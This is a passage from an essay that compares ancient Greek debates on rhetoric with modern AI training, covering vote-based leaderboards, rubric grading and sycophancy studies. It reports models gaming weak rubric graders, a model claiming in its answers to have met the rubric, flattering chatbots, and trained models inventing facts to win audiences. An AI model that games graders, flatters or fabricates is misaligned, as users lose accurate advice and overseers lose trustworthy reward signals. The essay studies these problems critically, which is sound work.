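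Meta denied training on test questions. But it later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, as Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

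The experimental version fell only three places after correction for length and formatting, while the standard version ranked thirty places below it. Many models had nearly equal scores, so the ranks exaggerate the difference. Even so, the correction probably missed much of what won the votes. Statisticians can correct only for features they have thought to measure, and a model may learn to use others during training.

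Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the Arena before the Llama 4 release, and that the operators let a few developers withhold scores they didn't want to publish. The best score tends to overstate a version's true level, even if all the versions are equally good. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the best of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high.

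Developers can also train on the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to please voters and how much came from learning to answer the kinds of question they ask.

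This is good evidence for Plato's claim that spectators who vote become the poets' teachers. His claim that the spectators' own taste gets worse is harder to test, because researchers would have to follow the same voters for years.

### Many judges together

Aristotle's *Politics* (III.11) defends the crowd that Plato distrusted. People who are individually ordinary may judge better together than a few good people, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner that one person pays for (1281b1–3). In music and poetry, different people understand different parts, and together they understand the whole (1281b7–10).

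The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives some support to a version of this. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of picking the better answer, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each voter's chance is only 40%, that falls to about 2%. A shared liking for long answers can push voters below 50% when the longer answer is the worse one, and adding more voters then makes the wrong result more likely.

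Aristotle's argument requires people to combine what they know, and a vote doesn't do that. Arena voters, like Athenian jurors, don't deliberate first. Suppose five people compare two answers about buying a house, and only one, who knows tax law, notices that the more readable answer would lead to a large tax bill. If they vote without talking, that answer wins four to one, even though a discussion could have alerted the other four to the mistake.

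Aristotle doesn't think his claim holds for every crowd, since the same argument would then apply to animals (1281b15–20). He would keep ordinary citizens out of the highest offices but let them elect officials and call them to account (1281b25–34). He thinks ordinary citizens are useful to the city when they meet with people of better judgment.

Aristotle also considers the objection that only doctors can judge whether a doctor has treated a patient properly (1281b38–1282a7). Part of his answer is that the user is sometimes the better judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, a helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook (1282a17–23).

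Plato's Socrates had said nearly the opposite in the *Theaetetus* (178d–e), where he argues that while a dinner is being prepared, the cook can predict better than the guest how much the guest will enjoy it. Both views can be right, because the guest becomes the authority after eating. In the experiment on hindsight feedback, shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned whether their purchases were suitable. A user's approval is therefore better evidence after the user has acted on the advice, but people usually press the thumbs-up button before then.

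Users may never be able to judge some things from experience, such as whether a diagnosis was sound. Experts are the obvious people to ask, but they disagree too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models' judgments of whether answers met particular criteria with those of medical and science specialists. The models' agreement with the specialists was about 80 on a scale of 100, within the range that earlier studies found between human graders.

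A developer also has to act on what expert testers report, which OpenAI failed to do before it released the flattering GPT-4o update. Plato said that a judge needs courage as well as knowledge, and so does anyone who has to choose between the concerns of expert testers and the approval of users.

Specialists don't have time to read millions of training answers, but they can write down in advance what a good answer should contain. Doctors did this for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that researchers use to test models.

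### Rules that leave the judge little to decide

Aristotle recommends a similar division of work for the courts (*Rhetoric* 1354a31–b16). He says good laws should settle as many points as possible and leave very few to the judges. A city can find one or a few sensible lawmakers more easily than a large number. Lawmakers also have time to think, while courts decide at short notice. His most important reason is that lawmakers deal with general and future cases, while judges have particular people in front of them, and friendship, hatred or self-interest can cloud their view. Judges still have to decide what happened, because no lawmaker can foresee that.

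A rubric does something like this for training. A person or, often, another model writes a list of weighted criteria for a request. A grader, usually a language model, then checks only whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that comes from desirable features the answer has and undesirable features it avoids.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for stating a dose of paracetamol, 3 for listing warning signs, 2 for explaining when to call a doctor, and 5 for not recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that leaves out only the warning signs scores 12 out of 15, or 0.8. It would score the same if the dose were wrong, because any stated dose gets the 5 points.

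Aristotle's laws were general, whereas most rubrics of this sort cover a single request. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that guides training with one fixed set of principles, is closer to what he had in mind.

#### Graders that models can fool

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using rubrics to grade its answers. The grader was either a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how many of the grader's newly awarded credits all three panel models rejected.

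With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistaken credits by cause. In 36%, a criterion required several things and the grader gave credit for an answer that met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer had left out or only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact claim. A grader that fills in an unstated claim resembles the listeners of Aristotle's short arguments, which work by letting them supply a missing premise. The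 weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

The weak grader's scores kept rising until the end of training, so they gave no warning. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the trained model instead. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was hidden. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores in every run, and with the weak grader it stopped narrowing partway through training.

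A model can also output text telling the grader that it has done well. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that, during training, increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when it had left out the derivation or explanation the user wanted. After 600 steps, all eight of its sampled answers received full marks on 41% of requests, so for those requests the model could not learn from the rubric score which answer was best. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text and could give no credit for such claims alone.

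Aristotle says that a litigant should only show that something did or did not happen, and that the judge must decide for himself whether it is important or just (1354a26–31). He also says that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's ruler before using it (1354a24–26). Similarly, if a developer reuses a grader that models have learned to fool, every later measurement will be wrong.

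#### Rubrics with too few prohibitions

Even with a perfect grader, the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the version trained by the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged the answers as a whole without them. The panel also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7, without the rubrics.

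| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors or things it should avoid. Errors are harder to put in a rubric because nobody can list every way an answer could be wrong or beside the point. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. These findings are correlations, though, and all the judges were models.

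Aristotle praises the Areopagus, an old Athenian court, for forbidding speakers to talk about anything outside the case (1354a18–24). The rubrics contained little like that rule. Aristotle also accepts that general laws can't be precise about every case, and in the *Politics* he has officials decide where the laws can't (1282b1–6). A developer could similarly combine a rubric with a judgment of the whole answer, but that would bring back a judge the model can learn to please.

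Other researchers change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at every step, so that the model doesn't keep training against the same list. Athens similarly drew its jury panels by lot, which made it harder to prepare a speech for particular jurors. But a criterion that the rubric's author forgot will still be missing when others are dropped at random.

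### Answers that a program can check

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (7b–d), Socrates says that people can settle a disagreement about number by counting and one about weight by using a scale. The disputes that make them enemies are about what is just, fine or good. Training with verifiable rewards relies on questions of the first sort. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, or runs its code against tests, and gives the reward only if the result is correct. Flattery has no effect on this check, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe the method as highly effective in mathematics and coding.

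Rewarding a model through automatic checks still depends on people's choices, because somebody has to select the problems and write the tests. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody included. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions earns the reward about half the time, however bad its reasoning. Such rewards also don't measure how easily a reader can check the work. When OpenAI trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, its solutions became harder for people to check.

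Even here, a better score after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything new from the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved substantially even though the reward was spurious.

The greatest limitation of checking answers with a program is that it works for only some questions. A program can check the arithmetic in a family's budget, but not whether the family should spend the money on a holiday or a grandmother's care.

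### Questions without an answer key

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Protagoras defends common judgment on political questions. Socrates has argued that the Athenians must not think political virtue can be taught, since they let anyone advise them on government. Protagoras replies with a myth (322c–323a). Zeus sends Hermes to bring justice and respect to human beings, and Hermes asks whether to give them only to a few, as with medicine, where one doctor serves many people. Zeus tells him to give everyone a share, because cities can't exist if only a few have them. Protagoras concludes that the Athenians are right to hear advice on government from everybody.

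Protagoras also gives an explanation that doesn't involve gods. Children learn what is just and unjust from nurses, parents, schoolteachers and laws (Plato, *Protagoras* 325c–326d). He says Socrates sees no teachers of virtue because everyone teaches it, just as people learn to speak Greek without a special teacher (327e–328a). Even the most unjust person brought up under laws would look just compared with people who had no laws (327c–d). Protagoras adds that some people teach virtue a little better than others, and he counts himself as one of these better teachers.

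This argument supports the claim that most adults have some competence in ordinary morality, but it gives less support to the claim that they are right. If a whole city uses a word in a certain way, that is what the word means there, and no expert can overrule the speakers. But a whole city can agree on an unjust law, unless justice is also whatever the city believes it to be.

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (167c), Protagoras accepts that whatever seems right to a city is right for it, for as long as the city thinks so. He argues that wise people can still improve the city by making better things seem right to it. Similarly, he says, a sick man isn't mistaken when food tastes bitter to him, but a doctor can change his condition so that it tastes pleasant (166e–167a).

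Socrates answers that people in danger from war, disease or storms look for someone who *knows* more than they do, so they believe that some opinions are false (170a–b). He adds that most people reject Protagoras's doctrine, and that Protagoras has to accept their opinion as true (171a–c). This second argument is too quick, because Protagoras has to admit only that his doctrine is false *for them*, and Socrates drops those words. Socrates has a stronger argument when he suggests that Protagoras might make an exception for health, since not every woman, child or animal knows what will cure it (171e). Once Protagoras admits that, "better" can't mean only what seems better to the patient.

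The defence is strongest where there is no fact to get right beyond how things seem to the people concerned. If a couple asks for a funnier opening to a wedding speech, their laughter is the best test, and a vote among the guests would be the next best. An expert on comedy could predict whether they would laugh, but couldn't overrule their judgement. Plato's concession about a democracy in music covers this case. A dose of medicine is at the other extreme, because it can be wrong however many users are satisfied with it.

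Deciding whose approval should count is harder for moral and personal questions. They have no answer key, but the person asking is often a party to the dispute. Protagoras argues for hearing the whole city, not for letting each man judge his own quarrel. The choice of public also matters, since Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims and the annotators from five countries did not.

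Where people's values differ, a single reward model loses information that Protagoras would have wanted to keep. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice. Training with a light penalty for drifting from the original model will then give nearly everyone blunt advice. A developer could let each user choose, which works for differences in taste. But a model that adapts its claims as well as its manner is flattering people, and giving models a profile of the user has increased inappropriate agreement.

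Many requests also mix these kinds of question. The parent of the feverish child needs a correct dose, a calm tone and perhaps an opinion on whether to wake the other parent. A program could check the dose against a table, and the parent is the best judge of the tone. If the whole answer gets a single vote, a reassuring tone can make up for a wrong dose.

Protagoras let a pupil who didn't want to pay the full fee go to a temple, swear to what he thought the lessons were worth, and pay that amount (*Protagoras* 328b–c). The pupil judged after the course, under oath and with his own money, whereas a person who rates an AI model's answer with a thumbs-up button is asked for less. But by the time the pupil judged the lessons, he had spent months learning from Protagoras what good advice sounds like, which could have influenced his judgment.

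## Does the wish to be believed make a speaker honest?

Isocrates argued that a speaker who wants to persuade the same people for years needs their trust and will therefore try to deserve it. People who rate a model's answer with a vote or a thumbs-up judge only that answer. But if Isocrates was right, developers that compete for users year after year have a reason to make their models truthful, even if individual raters reward something else.

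### A good name as an argument

Isocrates, in the *Antidosis*, a defence of his life's work that he wrote at eighty-two as if for a trial, argues roughly as follows (271–278):

1. Since nobody can know for certain what to do or say, wisdom means usually judging well.
2. Someone who wants to make admirable speeches will choose great causes that serve the common good, because he will get nowhere with unjust or petty ones.
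3. He will support them with the finest examples of human conduct, and the habit of studying these will influence how he lives.
4. People believe a man of good repute more readily than a man under a cloud, and a man's life is a weightier argument than his words.
5. So the more he wants to persuade people, the harder he will try to be honourable and to have their esteem.

Isocrates adds that a proof helps only the point it supports, whereas a good name makes everything a man says more persuasive (280).

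Step 5 treats being honourable and being esteemed as one goal. They coincide only if the speaker must face the same people again, they remember what he told them, and their opinion of him depends on how he has actually behaved. None of these conditions holds for a man who sells a lame horse at a fair and leaves town before the buyer notices. The audience must also prefer honesty to being pleased.

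Isocrates himself provides some evidence against his argument. He wrote the *Antidosis* because he had learned from a lawsuit that many Athenians had the wrong idea of him (4–8), so by his own account his reputation didn't match his conduct. In the same speech, he also describes how the Athenians tried and fined his pupil Timotheus, a very successful general who would not court the public. Isocrates says he had warned Timotheus that most people prefer a man who flatters them to one who does them good (133).

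### Character made by the speech

Aristotle agrees that character is almost the most effective means of persuasion a speaker has (*Rhetoric* 1356a13). But he says the audience's trust should come from the speech itself, not from what people thought of the speaker before he began (1356a8–10). That suits a court, where the jurors might know nothing about either litigant.

Aristotle says a speaker wins listeners' trust by seeming to have good sense, good character and goodwill (1378a6–19). Someone without good sense forms wrong opinions. Someone of bad character may form right opinions but not say what he thinks. A sensible, decent man who doesn't care about his listeners may fail to recommend what he knows to be best.

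Isocrates held that a speaker earns credibility over a lifetime, while Aristotle thought he could establish it within a single speech. But a speaker who can show good character through a speech can also fake it. A chatbot's answer can seem sensible and well-meaning because it is calm and balanced, opens with a kind word and admits it may be mistaken, whether or not its advice is good.

Plato would probably have told Isocrates that a speaker only has to seem good to be believed. In the *Republic* (361a–b), Glaucon describes the perfectly unjust man, who commits the worst crimes while keeping the best reputation for justice, and can talk his way out if any of them come to light. This man also wants to be believed, but honest conduct is only one way to achieve that, and often a demanding one. Much later, Socrates replies that clever wrongdoers are like runners who start fast and fade before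 the finish, and that people usually find them out (613b–c). His reply too depends on people watching a wrongdoer for long enough to find him out.

### Does trust follow accuracy?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

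The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. The "unsure" students had little confidence about the question they were discussing. The "confident" students had answered correctly and were about 95% sure, so the adviser was arguing for a wrong answer. Their experiment didn't include an adviser that was right half the time, so that column is blank for them.

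| Students | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, saw the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, didn't see them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident, saw the answers | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident, didn't see them | 38% | – | 48% |

Students' trust in the model followed its record when they saw the answers. When they didn't, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Trust also started high and fell only when students saw mistakes, whereas in Isocrates' account a good name takes years of effort to earn.

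Even with feedback, an adviser's good record can lead people to believe something false. The 67% in the table are people who had been almost sure of a correct answer until a reliable adviser talked them out of it. The adviser gained their trust by telling the truth four times and then used that trust to pass off a falsehood, as Glaucon's unjust man might.

Students also couldn't tell why an adviser had been wrong. After seeing it fail every time, they rated accidental error and deliberate deception about equally likely. In Aristotle's terms, they could tell that the adviser lacked good sense or good character, but not which. Of the advisers' strategies, flattering the student was the most closely associated with success.

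The participants were psychology students who had five short conversations with a model that was allowed to lie, and few real assistants are wrong every time. But most users are more like the students who never saw the answers, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

### Do flatterers lose their audience?

Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, reports a National Bureau of Economic Research study in which only 20% to 45% of paying users were still with their first AI provider after a year. If users leave at a steady rate, a developer can expect roughly 7 to 15 more monthly payments from each current subscriber.

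That gives a rough idea of when honesty pays. Suppose a falsehood brings in *g* extra months' fees per user, a fraction *d* of users catch it and cancel, and each of them would otherwise have paid for *L* more months. Honesty is the better business if

$$d \times L > g$$

If the falsehood is worth one month's fee, honesty pays only if more than about 7% to 14% of users catch the falsehood and leave. If nobody learns the right answer, *d* stays near zero, and how long the relationship would have lasted doesn't matter.

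Flattery is a harder case, because users may notice it and like it. Cheng and colleagues found that people said they were more likely to return to a flattering chatbot. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. These participants were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

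Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned assistant every other day. Users of the affirming assistant felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Isocrates expected repeated dealings to favour the honest speaker, but in this study they favoured the affirming assistant.

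People seem to want only so much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give away. Some first talked with a standard chatbot, which already favoured whatever the person was leaning towards, and others with a version prompted to flatter more. People found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this tendency had not grown since 2024.

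The two studies are compatible because Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality on personal problems, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with more, mostly on economic choices. Together they suggest that users want a moderate amount of flattery, so competition may keep models moderately flattering without making them more candid. A moderate amount may also do less harm than people fear. The standard chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would drive them apart. The more flattering version had no clear effect either way.

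In OpenAI's own trials, people who tried the flattering GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' choices had improved little in science or reasoning. The model was still very popular with users.

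GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One of the goals he circulated was a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

None of this proves that OpenAI lost users because it cut back on flattery. Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, put ChatGPT at 910 million weekly users, short of the billion OpenAI had hoped for by the end of 2025, but OpenAI also faced stronger competitors. When it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used that model every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them protested loudly, but most people had moved on or had used whatever the default was.

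*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 9.5% of the online user discussions it examined expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's flattery, while about 10% welcomed it. Only 1.3% made the complaint Isocrates would have expected, that a chatbot which validates everything gives feedback nobody can trust.

### Competing for a simulated audience

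In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how competing for an audience changes a model. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose one. The model then learned to imitate the winning messages and to predict the comments.

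A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresented products and invented facts. The table shows how often the simulated audience chose the trained model's messages over the original version's, and how many of the trained model's messages GPT-4o flagged.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
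| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

After training, one model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the news story was at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

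The changes are smaller than they seem from the paper's best-known figure. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about 4 pitches in 1,024. Llama won more readers on social media while inventing less. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales rose again, but disinformation in elections did not rise on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the training made the pitches more attractive. This doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

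Lying more doesn't always bring more success. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models that bid against each other lied more when explicitly permitted to deceive, but they didn't win more often.

*Moloch's Bargain* is weak evidence against Isocrates because it leaves out the conditions he relied on. The simulated audience never met the same speaker twice, had no source to check, and lost nothing by believing a falsehood. El and Zou suggest that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. The experiment shows what competition can do when an audience cannot hold past falsehoods against a speaker, and a user who never learns that an answer was wrong is in the same position.

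### What a bad name has changed

Public embarrassment has led developers to change their models. After users ridiculed the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) committed the company to testing for sycophancy and to publishing known limitations with its updates. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials looked good. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which brings something like Isocrates' repeated dealings into training. (Users of the affirming assistant were satisfied for three weeks, though, so long-term satisfaction is no guarantee of good advice.)

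Users' complaints can also improve accuracy. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

Ridicule works best on mistakes that anyone can recognise. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential, everyone who read the reply could find it funny. A reply that wrongly takes a user's side against their sister isn't funny in that way, and nobody else may ever see it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that the restored version of GPT-4o was also too flattering, but it remained the default for months.

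A company's reputation can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, according to Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's Claude went to the top of the App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). The analytics firm Similarweb, quoted in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026), cautioned that wider interest in AI tools may have contributed.

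This resembles what Isocrates called the argument of a man's life, in which people judged a speaker by what he did outside his speeches. But people can't tell from a developer's choice of customers whether its model gives the right dose of a medicine. And if a good reputation makes everything a speaker says more persuasive, people are also more likely to believe his mistakes.

### Making past errors count

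Isocrates was right that much advice concerns matters on which nobody has certain knowledge. No science can settle whether someone should change jobs or forgive a brother, so no speaker can meet Plato's demand for knowledge on such questions. The best available adviser is one whose judgment is usually good. But reputation is least reliable on these questions, because someone who stays in a job never finds out how the other one would have gone, and so can't easily tell good judgment from agreeable talk.

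Where outcomes do become known, people can measure how reliable an adviser's judgment is. If an assistant gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. But few users could keep such a record on their own. Suppose one assistant makes a mistake in 5% of its answers and another in 10%. Someone who checks 20 answers from each will see the worse assistant make more mistakes only about 61% of the time. With 2,000 answers from each, the worse assistant would almost always make more mistakes.

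Public records that pool many people's checks of a model's answers could make its reputation depend on accuracy in a way that individual experience can't. The records would have to cover the kinds of questions people ask, and someone other than the developer would have to keep them. A leaderboard built from votes doesn't serve this purpose, because it records approval rather than accuracy.

Assistants could also help users remember past advice. ChatGPT can already draw on earlier conversations, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it can use them to mirror a person's tone. When someone asks about an investment, an assistant could use the same memory to remind them what it advised last time and how that turned out.

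A record of accuracy is useful only if it belongs to whoever is speaking now. An Athenian orator at sixty was the same man people had heard at forty. But a chatbot keeps its name when its developer replaces the model behind it, so people may trust the new model because of what the old one did. Axios notes that paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for only three months after its successor arrived. An accuracy record would have to start again with each version.

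The model also has no reputation of its own to protect. Ordinary preference training rewards it one answer at a time, so the developer's wish to be believed in the future affects the model only if the developer bases the reward partly on later outcomes, as hindsight feedback does.

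## Can good character be taught along with persuasion, and who answers for misuse?

People can use a public record of errors to decide which speakers to trust, but only after the errors have happened. Greek teachers of rhetoric argued about whether they could prevent such errors by making a pupil honest while teaching him to persuade, and about who was to blame if he turned out badly. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias first says that the teacher isn't to blame, then says that he would teach justice to a pupil who lacked it, and Socrates uses the second claim against the first.

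### The boxing teacher

Gorgias boasts that an orator could beat a doctor to the post of city physician, then warns that people should use rhetoric as they would any fighting skill (456c–457c). If a man learns to box at a wrestling school and then hits his parents, nobody should hate or exile his trainer. Gorgias argues that the trainer taught the skill for just use, against enemies and wrongdoers, and the pupil misused it, so the city should hate, exile or execute the pupil.

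Nobody in the dialogue had accused the teachers of anything, but Barney (2010), in *Gorgias' Defense*, hears an echo of Aristophanes' *Clouds*. In that play, a son comes home from Socrates' school, beats his father and argues that the beating was just. When he offers to beat his mother too, the father burns the school down.

Barney thinks Gorgias's comparison with boxing fails. People excuse boxing teachers because boxers attack their parents so rarely that no teacher could foresee it. If orators misused their skill as rarely, Gorgias wouldn't need a defence. Gorgias also doesn't mention doing anything to make his pupils behave. Olympiodorus, an ancient commentator on the dialogue, noticed that teachers like Gorgias didn't even warn their pupils against misuse.

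In the *Republic* (331c–d), Socrates says it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. The weapon would give the friend the means to do harm but no new motive. The example therefore counts against Gorgias if he replies that his lessons give nobody a new reason to do wrong. He had been advertising a means, the power to make slaves of experts, to an audience that included possible pupils.

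### How Socrates refutes Gorgias

Socrates asks whether a pupil must already know what is just, or will learn it from Gorgias, or will only learn to seem to know it (459d–e). Gorgias supposes that a pupil who didn't know would learn that from him as well (460a). Socrates then argues as follows (460a–461a):

1. Everyone Gorgias has trained knows what is just, either from before or from him.
2. Someone who has learned building is a builder, and someone who has learned medicine is a doctor.
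3. In the same way, someone who has learned what is just is just.
4. A just man acts justly and never wants to do wrong.
5. So nobody Gorgias has trained will want to do wrong.
6. But Gorgias said that some trained orators use rhetoric unjustly.

Step 3 is the weak point. Learning medicine makes someone a doctor, but it doesn't make him healthy, and he may still smoke. Likewise, someone who learned about justice would become an expert on it but might still cheat his neighbours. In the *Republic* (333e–334a), Socrates himself argues that whoever is best at guarding money is also best at stealing it. Step 3 holds only if nobody does wrong knowingly, which Socrates believes but doesn't argue for here.

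Polus attacks step 1 instead. He says that Gorgias was ashamed to admit that he doesn't teach justice (461b). Without step 1 the contradiction disappears, but Barney points out that Gorgias also loses his defence, which was that he passes on his skill *for just use*. If he doesn't teach justice, or teaches it knowing that it won't affect what his pupils do, he has no grounds for expecting them to use the skill justly. Barney quotes the philosopher Terence Irwin, who compares such a teacher to a dealer who sells guns to customers he knows are planning murder.

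An experiment by Wei and colleagues bears on step 3. They taught an AI model acting as a prosecutor to recognise fabricated evidence almost perfectly, but it kept using misleading tactics about as often as before. Knowing what justice is takes much more than recognising fabrications, so a follower of Socrates could reply that the model had never learned what mattered. But a developer can't act on that reply without some test of moral knowledge other than good behaviour.

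### Isocrates trains judgment

Isocrates mocked teachers who claimed to make their pupils just. He writes that they asked pupils to deposit their fees with a third party, which showed that they distrusted the people they promised to make honest (*Against the Sophists* 5–6). Plato has Socrates make much the same joke (*Gorgias* 519c–d).

Isocrates also objected to teachers who taught speaking as if it were the alphabet (10–13). Letters stay the same whoever uses them, but what one speaker has said is less useful to the next. A good speech has to suit its occasion and contain something new, which fixed rules cannot supply.

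Isocrates describes his own method in the *Antidosis* (180–192), which *Isocrates’ doctrine as evidenced in his own speeches* quotes at length. Pupils first learn the forms of speech, as wrestlers learn the holds. They then practise combining them to get better at judging what an occasion needs, since no system of knowledge covers every occasion. He ranks natural ability first, says experience can make up for much of what a pupil lacks in it, and puts instruction well behind both. A pupil who had mastered every principle could still be unable to say a word in front of a crowd if he lacked the nerve. The teacher has to show by example what he can't put into principles, so that pupils can pattern themselves on him (*Against the Sophists* 17–18).

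Isocrates promises less about character than Gorgias did. He repeats that no art can put justice into a depraved nature (*Antidosis* 274), but says people become better if they strongly desire to speak well and persuade others (275). He also says that everybody recognises the kind of virtue he urges, while his rivals dispute among themselves about the kind they teach (84).

Isocrates also accepts more responsibility for his pupils. He names eight early ones whom Athens rewarded with gold crowns (93–94). He tells the jury to credit the pupils themselves for their good conduct, but to punish him if any of them turned out bad (99–100).

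The offer was safe because he had invented the trial. Later in the same speech (251–253), he falls back on the boxing defence, saying people would praise the teacher and execute the pupil who misused what he had learned. His eight pupils are also poor evidence, because if natural ability matters most, they might have done as well without him. Isocrates also argues that wicked men wouldn't pay for his lessons, since anyone can be wicked for free (225), which would mean that his school attracted decent people to begin with.

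### A skill that serves either side

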